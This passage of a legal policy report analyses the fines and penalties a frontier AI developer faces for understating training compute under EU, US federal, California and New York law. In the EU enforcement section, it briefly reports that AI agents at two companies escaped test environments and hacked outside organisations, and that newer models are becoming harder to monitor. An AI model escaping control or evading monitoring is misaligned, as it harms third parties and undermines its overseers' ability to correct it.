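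The Commission can easily avoid most of these difficulties by following up a notification with a request for information that asks for the total compute and the calculation behind it. A provider that repeats a false figure in its reply then falls under ground (b) on either reading.

### From investigation to fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets out the procedure. Before opening formal proceedings, the European Commission can request documents or demand access to the model for an evaluation. That access can extend to source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and everything available to the provider's employees. An evaluator with the weights could count the parameters, P, but could not determine the number of training tokens, D, from them, so an evaluation would check only part of a compute figure.

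The Commission's approach to unanswered requests seems to come from competition law, under which it can send either a "simple" request or a binding decision. A company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* states that the Commission can fine a provider for silence only after a second request. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between two kinds of request, so on its wording the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring the first. If the Commission does wait for a second request before fining silence, a provider with something to hide risks less by ignoring the first request than by answering it falsely.

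When the Commission has a case, it opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes, and may ask for more time. On request, it can see the documents behind the findings, with trade secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, except the authorities' internal documents and other confidential material.

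The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, but it is unclear whether breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Ground (a) covers infringements of the AI Act itself, whereas the duty comes from the implementing regulation. On the narrow reading, ground (b) would not apply either, because there was no Article 91 request. A false defence may still help only temporarily, because the Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

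The regulation also allows interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A wrong number in a document would not normally meet that test, but an undeclared model already helping people to attack hospitals might. The regulation provides for these orders before proceedings open and doesn't mention issuing them afterwards.

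The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Any step in investigating the conduct, such as a request for information, restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time the case is before the Court of Justice.

If a provider gives a false answer in March 2027, the Commission has five years, until March 2032, to fine it for that answer. A follow-up request in March 2030 would restart the five years and move the deadline to March 2035. Further steps could extend it to March 2037, but no later unless there is a court case. If a provider misses a notification, the failure plausibly continues until it notifies, so the five years may not have begun. The same argument applies to false technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date. Once a fine is final, the Commission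 has five years to collect it, and certain steps restart that period too.

The European Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, but it announced that once its powers began, it would use fines against providers that were still not compliant. A provider that should have notified the Commission of a model in 2025 and still has not therefore risks a fine.

### Designation, ordered measures and withdrawal

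When the Commission designates an undeclared model as one with systemic risk, the provider's duties apply from the date the model passed the threshold. The provider will therefore already have missed its model evaluations, its risk assessments and any reports of serious incidents. These are further infringements under ground (a), and the Commission considers their duration when it sets the fine.

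The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider that falsely reports a figure of 0.9 × 10^25 may therefore still face the heavier duties. But after such a designation, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that has hidden its compute would much rather have the Commission designate its model for its capabilities than discover the true figure.

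After finding a problem, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can sometimes avoid such an order by offering commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering commitments, without a finding against them. For a provider that underreported, committing to do the missing safety work could be much cheaper than a fine.

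Withdrawal could cost a large provider more than the maximum fine. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion that earns a fifth of it from one model in the EU would lose €500 million in sales during a three-month withdrawal, compared with a maximum fine of €300 million. It would save some running costs but could lose customers permanently. A Commission spokesman raised the possibility of withdrawal and recall on 11 September, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but reserved these steps for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission seems unlikely to remove an otherwise safe model from the market because its provider understated a number, since it could order the provider to correct the figure and do the work it had avoided.

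The Commission also plans to start with discussions before using formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use formal powers when these are not enough. This suits providers that made honest mistakes. But it also gives a provider that lied a better chance to correct its figure quietly when the AI Office becomes suspicious, which lowers the probability p that the provider pays a fine.

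### Enforcement since August 2026

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv, citing an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of safety recommendations from outsiders, and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

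None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute, although companies can hardly check their models against the systemic-risk criteria without estimating their training compute. Mätzler adds only that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The first round appears, from the available evidence, to have covered how developers handle risk and copyright rather than the accuracy of their compute figures.

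The later requests also covered other subjects. In October, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

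By 6 December 2026, the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic had led to no formal proceedings or fines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings against both companies to open in December or January. If they do, the first decisions under Article 101 may concern risk management and the Act's exemption for research, and so may give providers little indication of the fine for reporting a false compute figure.

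The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take time. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office also has limited staff, with just over 40 people in its safety unit according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their compute use.

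### Fines for misleading the Commission in merger cases

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and describe their businesses accurately. Under the 2004 Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information.

In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, the first fine for misleading information under this regulation. During the 2014 review of its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, Facebook had said that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed linking its users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It found two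 infringements because Facebook had made the claim both in its merger notification and in reply to a request for information. The merger remained approved.

In April 2019, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for incorrect information it gave in January 2017, while seeking approval to buy the blade maker LM Wind. The company had said that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was offering a 12-megawatt turbine to potential customers. General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one within weeks, but the Commission still fined it.

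In May 2021, the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a maker of laboratory chemicals, €7.5 million for failing to disclose a research project called iCap during its 2015 takeover by Merck. The Commission had approved the merger on condition that the companies sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business. iCap was closely linked to that part and should have been included in the sale. The omission seems to have surfaced only after the approval. The Commission counted three infringements, one in a formal submission about the sale and two in replies to requests.

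In 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the investment firm KKR had misled it during the review of KKR's purchase of Telecom Italia's fixed-line network.

The legal maximums in this table are estimates from the companies' published turnover, with 1% for each infringement:

| Company | Fine | Infringements | Approximate maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
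| Facebook (2017) | €110 million | 2 | €500 million | 22% |
| General Electric (2019) | €52 million | 1 | €1 billion | 5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich (2021) | €7.5 million | 3 | €60 million to €525 million | 1% to 12% |

The range for Sigma-Aldrich depends on whether the maximum is 1% of its own sales before the takeover or 1% of the whole Merck group's turnover.

If the Commission fined a provider with a turnover of €10 billion the same share of the €300 million maximum that Facebook and General Electric paid of theirs, the fine would be between €15 million and €66 million. For a gain of €10 million, the break-even probability would rise from 3.3% to between 15% and 67%. Three cases are too few to establish a typical fine, and there are reasons to expect different fines for misreporting compute. Facebook's false statement did not change the outcome of the merger review, whereas a false compute figure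 can remove a model from the rules altogether, which is arguably more serious. On the other hand, the rules on counting compute are new and in places unclear, and a court may be more forgiving while providers learn them.

In the Facebook case, the Commission imposed two fines for the same false claim because it appeared in two documents. A provider that put a false compute total in its technical documentation and repeated it in reply to a request might likewise commit two infringements of the AI Act. Article 101 does not make clear whether the 3% ceiling would apply to each infringement or to both together.

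Facebook and General Electric were both exposed because they could not use what they had denied having without revealing it. WhatsApp had to change its public terms before Facebook could link WhatsApp accounts to its own, and General Electric had to show its turbine to customers. A developer can sell a model without revealing how much compute was used to train it, so the Commission is less likely to discover a false figure this way.

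## Penalties under the Defense Production Act and other US federal law

No US federal law currently requires AI developers to report their training compute. For about a year, until January 2025, the government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the largest developers to report their training runs. The Act is still in force, so the government could reinstate this requirement without new legislation, but the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Its fines are also far smaller than the EU's. Heavier federal penalties come from general laws against deception, most of which apply only once a developer has made a false statement.

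### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the President demand information, reports and sworn testimony from any person, require them to keep records, and inspect their books and premises, so far as this helps to administer the Act. Since 2003 this power has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

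The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses section 705 to send companies mandatory surveys. Its regulations, reprinted in its *Industrial Base Surveys*, require a "complete and adequate response" by a deadline. A company that gives only a total when the survey asks for details has not complied, so a developer asked for its number of chips, their running time and their utilisation could not reply only with "0.9 × 10^26 operations". Confidentiality agreements with customers or suppliers do not excuse a company from responding. BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could include a newly founded AI developer.

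If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that defies the court's order is in contempt, and the court can impose fines that grow each day until it complies. The European Commission may lack this kind of power. The power to inspect records is also useful for checking training compute, because officials could compare a reported utilisation figure with the developer's own logs.

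### The penalty clause

Section 705(c) applies to anyone who "willfully fails to perform any act required" by the section or by a rule or order made under it, or who willfully does something they prohibit. Conviction carries a fine of "not more than $10,000", up to a year in prison, or both.

In criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the person acted deliberately and knew it was unlawful. Prosecutors must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose a developer's true total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but it reports 0.9 × 10^26 in a survey. If it knew the true total and its duty to report it, the violation is willful. If it forgot to count its fine-tuning, however careless that was, it has committed no crime under section 705, though the same carelessness could lead to a fine in the EU.

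The clause punishes failure to do what section 705 requires but doesn't mention false answers. Prosecutors would argue that a knowingly false answer is not complete and adequate. They would probably be right, but they could avoid the argument by charging the developer under the false-statements statute, which covers lies directly.

Individuals can face prosecution too. BIS surveys typically include a certification by a company official that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. An executive who signs a figure they know to be false risks up to a year in prison. Under the general federal rules on fines, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an organisation can't use its assets to pay a fine imposed on an officer or employee unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it. This reduces the gap between the executive's incentives and the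 company's.

### How the general fine statute raises the maximum

The $10,000 figure is out of date, because courts can now impose larger fines. Section 3571 of Title 18, the general federal fine statute, sets maximum fines by class of offence, and a court may use the highest maximum that applies. An offence with a maximum prison term of one year is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind below a felony, and carries a maximum fine of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation.

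A lower fine in a particular statute applies only if that statute specifically exempts the offence from section 3571, and section 705 does not. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) uses the same reasoning for tax offences, whose statutory fines are also lower than the general ones. Some official texts still give the old number, including a federal emergency-management rule (eCFR, *Violations, penalties, and remedies*) that puts the maximum "provided by the Defense Production Act" at $10,000, a year in prison, or both. That is the maximum under the Act alone, without section 3571.

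Section 3571(d) also allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence, or twice the loss it caused to others. If a company gained $10 million from a willfully false answer, its maximum fine would be $20 million instead of $200,000. With F equal to 2g, the break-even probability is

p* = g / 2g = 1/2

Whatever the size of the gain, the maximum fine of twice the gain deters a risk-neutral company only if the probability of conviction is above 50%. If the company also loses its gain when convicted, this threshold, p*, falls to g/(g + 2g), or one third, where g is the gain. Both probabilities are high for an offence that is hard to detect and requires proof of willfulness.

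Prosecutors may also struggle to use this alternative. As the Justice Department explains, the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a jury must find the facts behind a higher maximum fine, including the amount of the gain, beyond reasonable doubt. A judge can also decline to use the alternative if calculating the gain would complicate or prolong sentencing too much. The gain from lying in a federal survey may also be small or hard to measure. A false figure in the EU can save a provider the cost of the systemic-risk duties, whereas a false survey answer might bring only secrecy and fewer follow-up questions. If prosecutors can't prove a gain, the maximum fine is $200,000. For a company that actually gained $10 million, p* would then be 5,000%, so the fine couldn't deter it even if conviction were certain.

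The House of Representatives' pending *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would raise the fine in section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. This would change little in practice, because section 3571 already allows fines of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. The bill would also limit the President to demanding necessary information, removing the discretion to demand whatever seems "appropriate".

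### From the 2023 executive order to voluntary oversight

President Joe Biden first applied section 705 to training compute through *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require companies developing, or planning to develop, very capable general-purpose models to report on their training activities, the security of the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

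The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, noted that the order based these requirements on a Cold War defence statute. Section 705 expressly authorises industry studies, and a survey of industry's capabilities is easier to justify on national defence grounds than a permanent system of safety reporting. No court ruled on how far the power extends.

In early 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent leading developers a mandatory survey under section 705. In September it proposed regular reporting. According to AGORA's summary, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies that trained models or acquired clusters above the thresholds would have had to notify BIS each quarter. They would also have had to answer its follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting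 requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. The proposal would have amended the existing survey regulations, as BIS noted when announcing it, without adding a new system of fines. Section 705(c) already punishes willful violations of any regulation made under section 705.

The proposal would also have required a company with nothing to report to affirm this each quarter in some cases. A developer that crosses a threshold and files nothing has made no statement for an investigator to disprove. If it signs an affirmation that it has nothing to report, it has made a false statement to a federal agency, which carries a longer prison term than a willful failure to report under section 705.

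BIS never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as expanding voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, without formal licensing or preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly prohibits such requirements, and describes this as an attempt to gain visibility into advanced systems without approving each release.

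A developer therefore has no standing federal duty to report its compute and faces no federal penalty for not volunteering it. It would have to report its compute if BIS sent it a survey asking for it. In a 2025 notice about its data collection, the Commerce Department still described section 705 surveys as mandatory, so they remain available for any industry it decides to study.

### What happens if the Act expires

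Congress has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records an extension from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026, and a later extension moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. Draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed that date to 11 December 2026. The President signed the resulting funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

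On 6 December 2026, the Act was due to expire in five days. The modernisation bill would extend it to 2031. In June, the bill's lead sponsor proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), and another member proposed a simple extension to September 2031. Neither proposal appears to have become law. Another short renewal is plausible, since Congress has often used them. The Act may also have a new use in controlling AI threats. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that Trump considers the Act and existing national security laws sufficient for this, while experts warn that nobody has tested these tools against frontier models.

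After the Act's powers expire, the government can still prosecute a company for lying before they ended, even if it starts the case afterwards. Its authority to demand new information is less certain. Section 705 lets the President collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which suggests that BIS could keep sending surveys until December 2028. But section 705 is not among the provisions that Congress exempted from expiry, so a company could argue that the whole section lapses too. Even if the two-year period applies, the information must still help to administer or enforce the Act. The government could easily show this for an investigation into an old violation, but less easily for a new survey of AI developers, because most of the powers the survey might inform would no longer exist. A developer could refuse to answer such a survey and let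 the courts decide whether BIS had the power to send it. If the developer sincerely believed that the power had ended, prosecutors would find it hard to prove that its refusal was willful.

### Lying to a federal agency

The law most likely to punish a false compute figure is section 1001 of Title 18, the false-statements statute. It criminalises "knowingly and willfully" making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement need not be under oath. It is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if nobody believed it. The maximum prison term is normally five years. Because that makes the offence a felony, section 3571 allows a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss.

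The statute can apply even if the agency had no right to the information. A company that volunteers a false figure to federal officials under the 2026 executive order can therefore commit the same offence as one that lies in a mandatory survey. The EU's rules are less clear about false figures that nobody requested.

Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. Without a reporting duty, a developer that says nothing about a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations has not violated this provision. The statute also does not normally cover lies told only to a state regulator, since those are outside federal jurisdiction.

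A literally true answer, such as an accurate figure for pre-training compute alone, is hard to prosecute even if officials mistake it for the total. Precise survey wording, such as "all operations used in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning", leaves much less room for answers that are true but misleading than "training compute" does.

Federal agencies can bar a contractor from new contracts for making false statements, which may be a bigger risk than the fine. A developer with $400 million a year in federal sales, for example, would lose far more from a three-year ban than from a $500,000 fine. Agencies decide case by case whether to bar a contractor, and may accept a promise of better internal controls instead.

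### Misleading investors and consumers

Securities law protects investors, so a false or misleading compute figure matters only if a reasonable investor would consider the inaccuracy important. A misstated number alone might not meet that test. A company would face greater legal risk if it told investors that its leading model was exempt from European or Californian rules while knowing that the model's true compute was above the threshold, because it would be hiding compliance costs and the risk of fines.

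The main anti-fraud provision, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and its Rule 10b-5, applies to sales of private as well as publicly traded shares. In civil cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or an investor must show intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. In the most serious cases, the SEC can seek about $1.2 million per violation from a company, or the company's gain if that is higher. A criminal conviction requires willfulness and carries up to 20 years in prison, with fines of up to $5 million for an individual and $25 million for a company.

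The rules are stricter for a company's first public sale of shares. If the registration document contains a material misstatement, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving fault, so even an honest error in a compute figure could be costly if it mattered to the share price. In a criminal case, investors' losses also count towards the alternative fine, so a false statement that cost them $300 million would raise the maximum to $600 million. A lie to a regulator usually causes no comparable loss, so the alternative fine adds little in an ordinary misreporting case.

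The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, which makes section 5 the easiest of these laws to apply to a careless mistake. But few consumers choose a chatbot by its training compute, and a figure given privately to a regulator doesn't reach them. The FTC would have a better case if a developer advertised that its model was small enough to fall outside safety rules.

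A first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act usually ends in an order to stop, with no fine. The FTC can seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of that order, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

| Law | Required mental state | Maximum fine for a company | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Willful | $200,000, or twice the gain or loss | 1 year |
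| False-statements statute | Knowing and willful | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss | 5 years |
| Securities fraud (criminal) | Willful | $25 million, or twice the gain or loss | 20 years |
| Securities fraud (civil, SEC) | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | About $1.2 million per violation, or the gain | None |
| FTC Act, section 5 | None | Usually none at first, then about $50,000 per violation of an order | None |

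### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give the federal government a standing role in overseeing frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

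A power to block a model could deter misreporting more than a fine, since a delayed launch can cost a large developer more than $500,000 in a day. But it would have this effect only if the regulator could use it when a developer hides or misstates compute, not just when a model has proved dangerous.

The bills would also affect the probability of being caught. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a developer that reported nothing would be releasing its model illegally and in public view. But if developers use their own compute figures to decide whether a model is advanced, the regulator would face the same problem as California. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have a better chance of noticing a training run that didn't match the reported figure, though most of the draft's measures would take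 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have less to gain by hiding a model from the federal regulator.

A separate bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would reportedly allow fines of $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would cost $10 million after 40 days and about $91 million after a year. If a company gains $10 million from underreporting and has a 10% chance of being fined, the expected penalty would equal the gain after 400 days. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on when the fine starts to accrue. A fine that runs from the day of the false or missing report grows for as long as the violation lasts. If it runs only from the day the regulator gives notice, a company could underreport for years, correct its figure within a week of the notice, and owe at most $1.75 million.

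## Civil penalties in California and New York

California and New York have passed AI laws with civil penalties (fines that need no criminal conviction) ahead of Congress. The penalties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) have applied since January 2026, and those in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will apply from 1 January 2027. Neither law names a false compute figure as a violation. A large developer that understates its compute is liable mainly because it then fails to publish required documents. A smaller developer faces no penalty under either law.

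### California's ban on false statements

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about their management of that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frontier AI frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

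Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and announces 0.9 × 10^26. The model is still a frontier model, because the true total determines its status. But the announcement is about the model's compute, not its dangers, so on an ordinary reading the ban does not cover it. The Attorney General could argue that legislators chose compute as the threshold because it tracks dangerous capabilities, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, as one of its closing clauses requires. A court would probably find this unconvincing, because almost any fact about a model has some bearing on its risk, and legislators could easily have added compute to the list of subjects the ban covers.

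The Attorney General would have a better case if the developer drew a conclusion about risk from the false figure, such as "Our model is too small to cause a catastrophe," because that is a statement about catastrophic risk. The developer would also make a false statement about compliance if its framework promised new safety tests whenever training compute had grown fourfold, and it hid that growth while saying that it followed the framework.

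The ban doesn't contain the word "knowingly", so the Attorney General need not prove that the developer knew its statement was false, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer that says nothing about its compute cannot breach the ban. A developer that only wants to keep the figure secret need not lie, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

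### Liability for missing documents

The penalty clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives in full, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

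The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

A large developer that wrongly places its model below 10^26 operations will normally publish neither a framework nor a transparency report for it. To win a penalty, the Attorney General must prove that the true total was above the threshold and that the developer did not publish the documents. The Attorney General does not have to show that the developer ever stated a figure. The developer is liable whether it lied or miscalculated, because this part of the clause has no state-of-mind requirement and the good-faith exception covers only statements. An honest mistake should still count as less severe and lead to a smaller penalty.

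The number of missing documents depends on what else the developer has built. An established company that hides one model already has a framework for its other models, so it may be missing only a transparency report. If the framework commits it to testing every frontier model and it skips the tests for the hidden one, it also breaches the framework. A newcomer with no published framework can't breach one, but failing to publish one is a violation.

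A company doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, since that duty begins when it makes the model available to others. It must still have the framework, and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that has not assessed that risk could argue that it has no summary to send.

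### How courts might count violations

SB 53 does not define "violation", so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a large developer releases its first frontier model and two substantially modified versions within a year, and wrongly treats all three as below the threshold. It has then failed to publish four required documents: a framework and three transparency reports. If the court treats the wrong classification as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If it counts each missing document, which fits the wording better, the maximum is $4 million.

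SB 53 probably does not count each day as a separate violation, because it does not mention days, and legislatures usually specify a daily penalty when they want one. Daily counting would produce far larger penalties, up to $365 million for a single report that is a year late. Under the more likely ways of counting violations, a company that gains $10 million from underreporting and keeps the money would profit even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty.

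### Smaller developers above the threshold

The $500 million revenue test leaves some developers of very large models outside the penalty clause. A start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold $50 million of services is a frontier developer but not a large one, even if it has raised $3 billion from investors. It must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 provides no penalty even if it does none of these things. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays outside the penalty clause until January 2028.

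Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not customers, competitors or city governments. Cities also can't set their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, because SB 53 overrides such local laws adopted since the start of 2025.

The Attorney General might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts let plaintiffs use a breach of another statute as the "unlawful" practice, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. A start-up that published no transparency report could therefore face a claim. The start-up would reply that legislators deliberately spared smaller developers, and a court might agree.

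California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related false advertising law, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. That case involved a great many communications with doctors and patients, whereas a court might count a missing transparency report as one violation and impose $2,500. A court order to publish the report would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

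### New York's false-statement ban and higher maximums

The RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies California's ban on false statements almost word for word, so it too covers a false compute figure only when the figure is part of a statement about catastrophic risk or the framework. The Act's original ban, as the National Law Review describes it, applied only to developers that acted "knowingly", but it covered falsehoods and misleading omissions on any subject in the documents the Act required. A developer that deliberately put a false compute figure in one of those documents would have breached it. Under the amended text, the state does not have to prove knowledge, but the ban usually will not cover such a figure.

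New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes fines "starting at $1 million", but the statute sets maximums, so a court can impose less. As in California, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The penalty clause covers large developers' false statements about both catastrophic risk and their frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk says the Act provides no enforcement against frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, but this is true only of the smaller ones.

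The Act does not define a "subsequent" violation. If the developer with four missing documents had operated in New York, each document after the first might count as a subsequent violation, making the maximum penalty $10 million. If a violation is subsequent only when a court has already penalised an earlier one, the maximum would be $4 million. Courts often read penalty clauses in the defendant's favour, which would support the lower figure.

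### The disclosure statement and new rules

New York's disclosure statement, which has no counterpart in California, carries its own penalty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. After notice and a hearing, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge $1,000 for each day the company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it.

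This provision could become the only penalty in either state that applies directly to a false compute figure. If the office decides to ask for training compute in the statement, a wrong figure is false information regardless of what it implies about risk. The provision does not require knowledge and has no good-faith exception. It is less clear when the daily charge begins, because "fails to correct" suggests that the company must first have a chance to correct the figure, perhaps after the office's notice. In that case, an undetected lie would incur no daily charge for the time it went unnoticed.

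The daily charge alone is too small to deter a large developer. It comes to $365,000 a year, so it would take more than 27 years to reach $10 million. But the Act allows other penalties on top of it. A disclosure statement with a false figure is arguably not a "compliant document", so the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a subsequent violation.

The Act divides the office's running costs among large frontier developers, so a company that hides its status as one also avoids paying its share. This adds to its gain from underreporting, though the office can recover the unpaid share if it finds out.

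The office could also use its rulemaking power to require a compute figure for each new model, and the method used to calculate it, instead of waiting for the disclosure statement's two-year renewal or a material change. The Attorney General could probably penalise a company that ignored such a rule, because the penalty clause covers documents required "under this article" and the office would make the rule under that article. A developer might contest this in court. According to Davis Polk, the office must publish proposed rules and take comments before adopting them.

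California has no equivalent power. Legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covers, so the state would probably need a new statute to require developers to report compute figures.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to file disclosure statements in New York and face no penalties under the RAISE Act. The drafting is slightly confusing because the daily charge applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", which the Act never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. As in California, the Attorney General could use older laws against illegal or deceptive business practices, since the Act does not limit remedies under other laws.

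### How the maximum penalties fell

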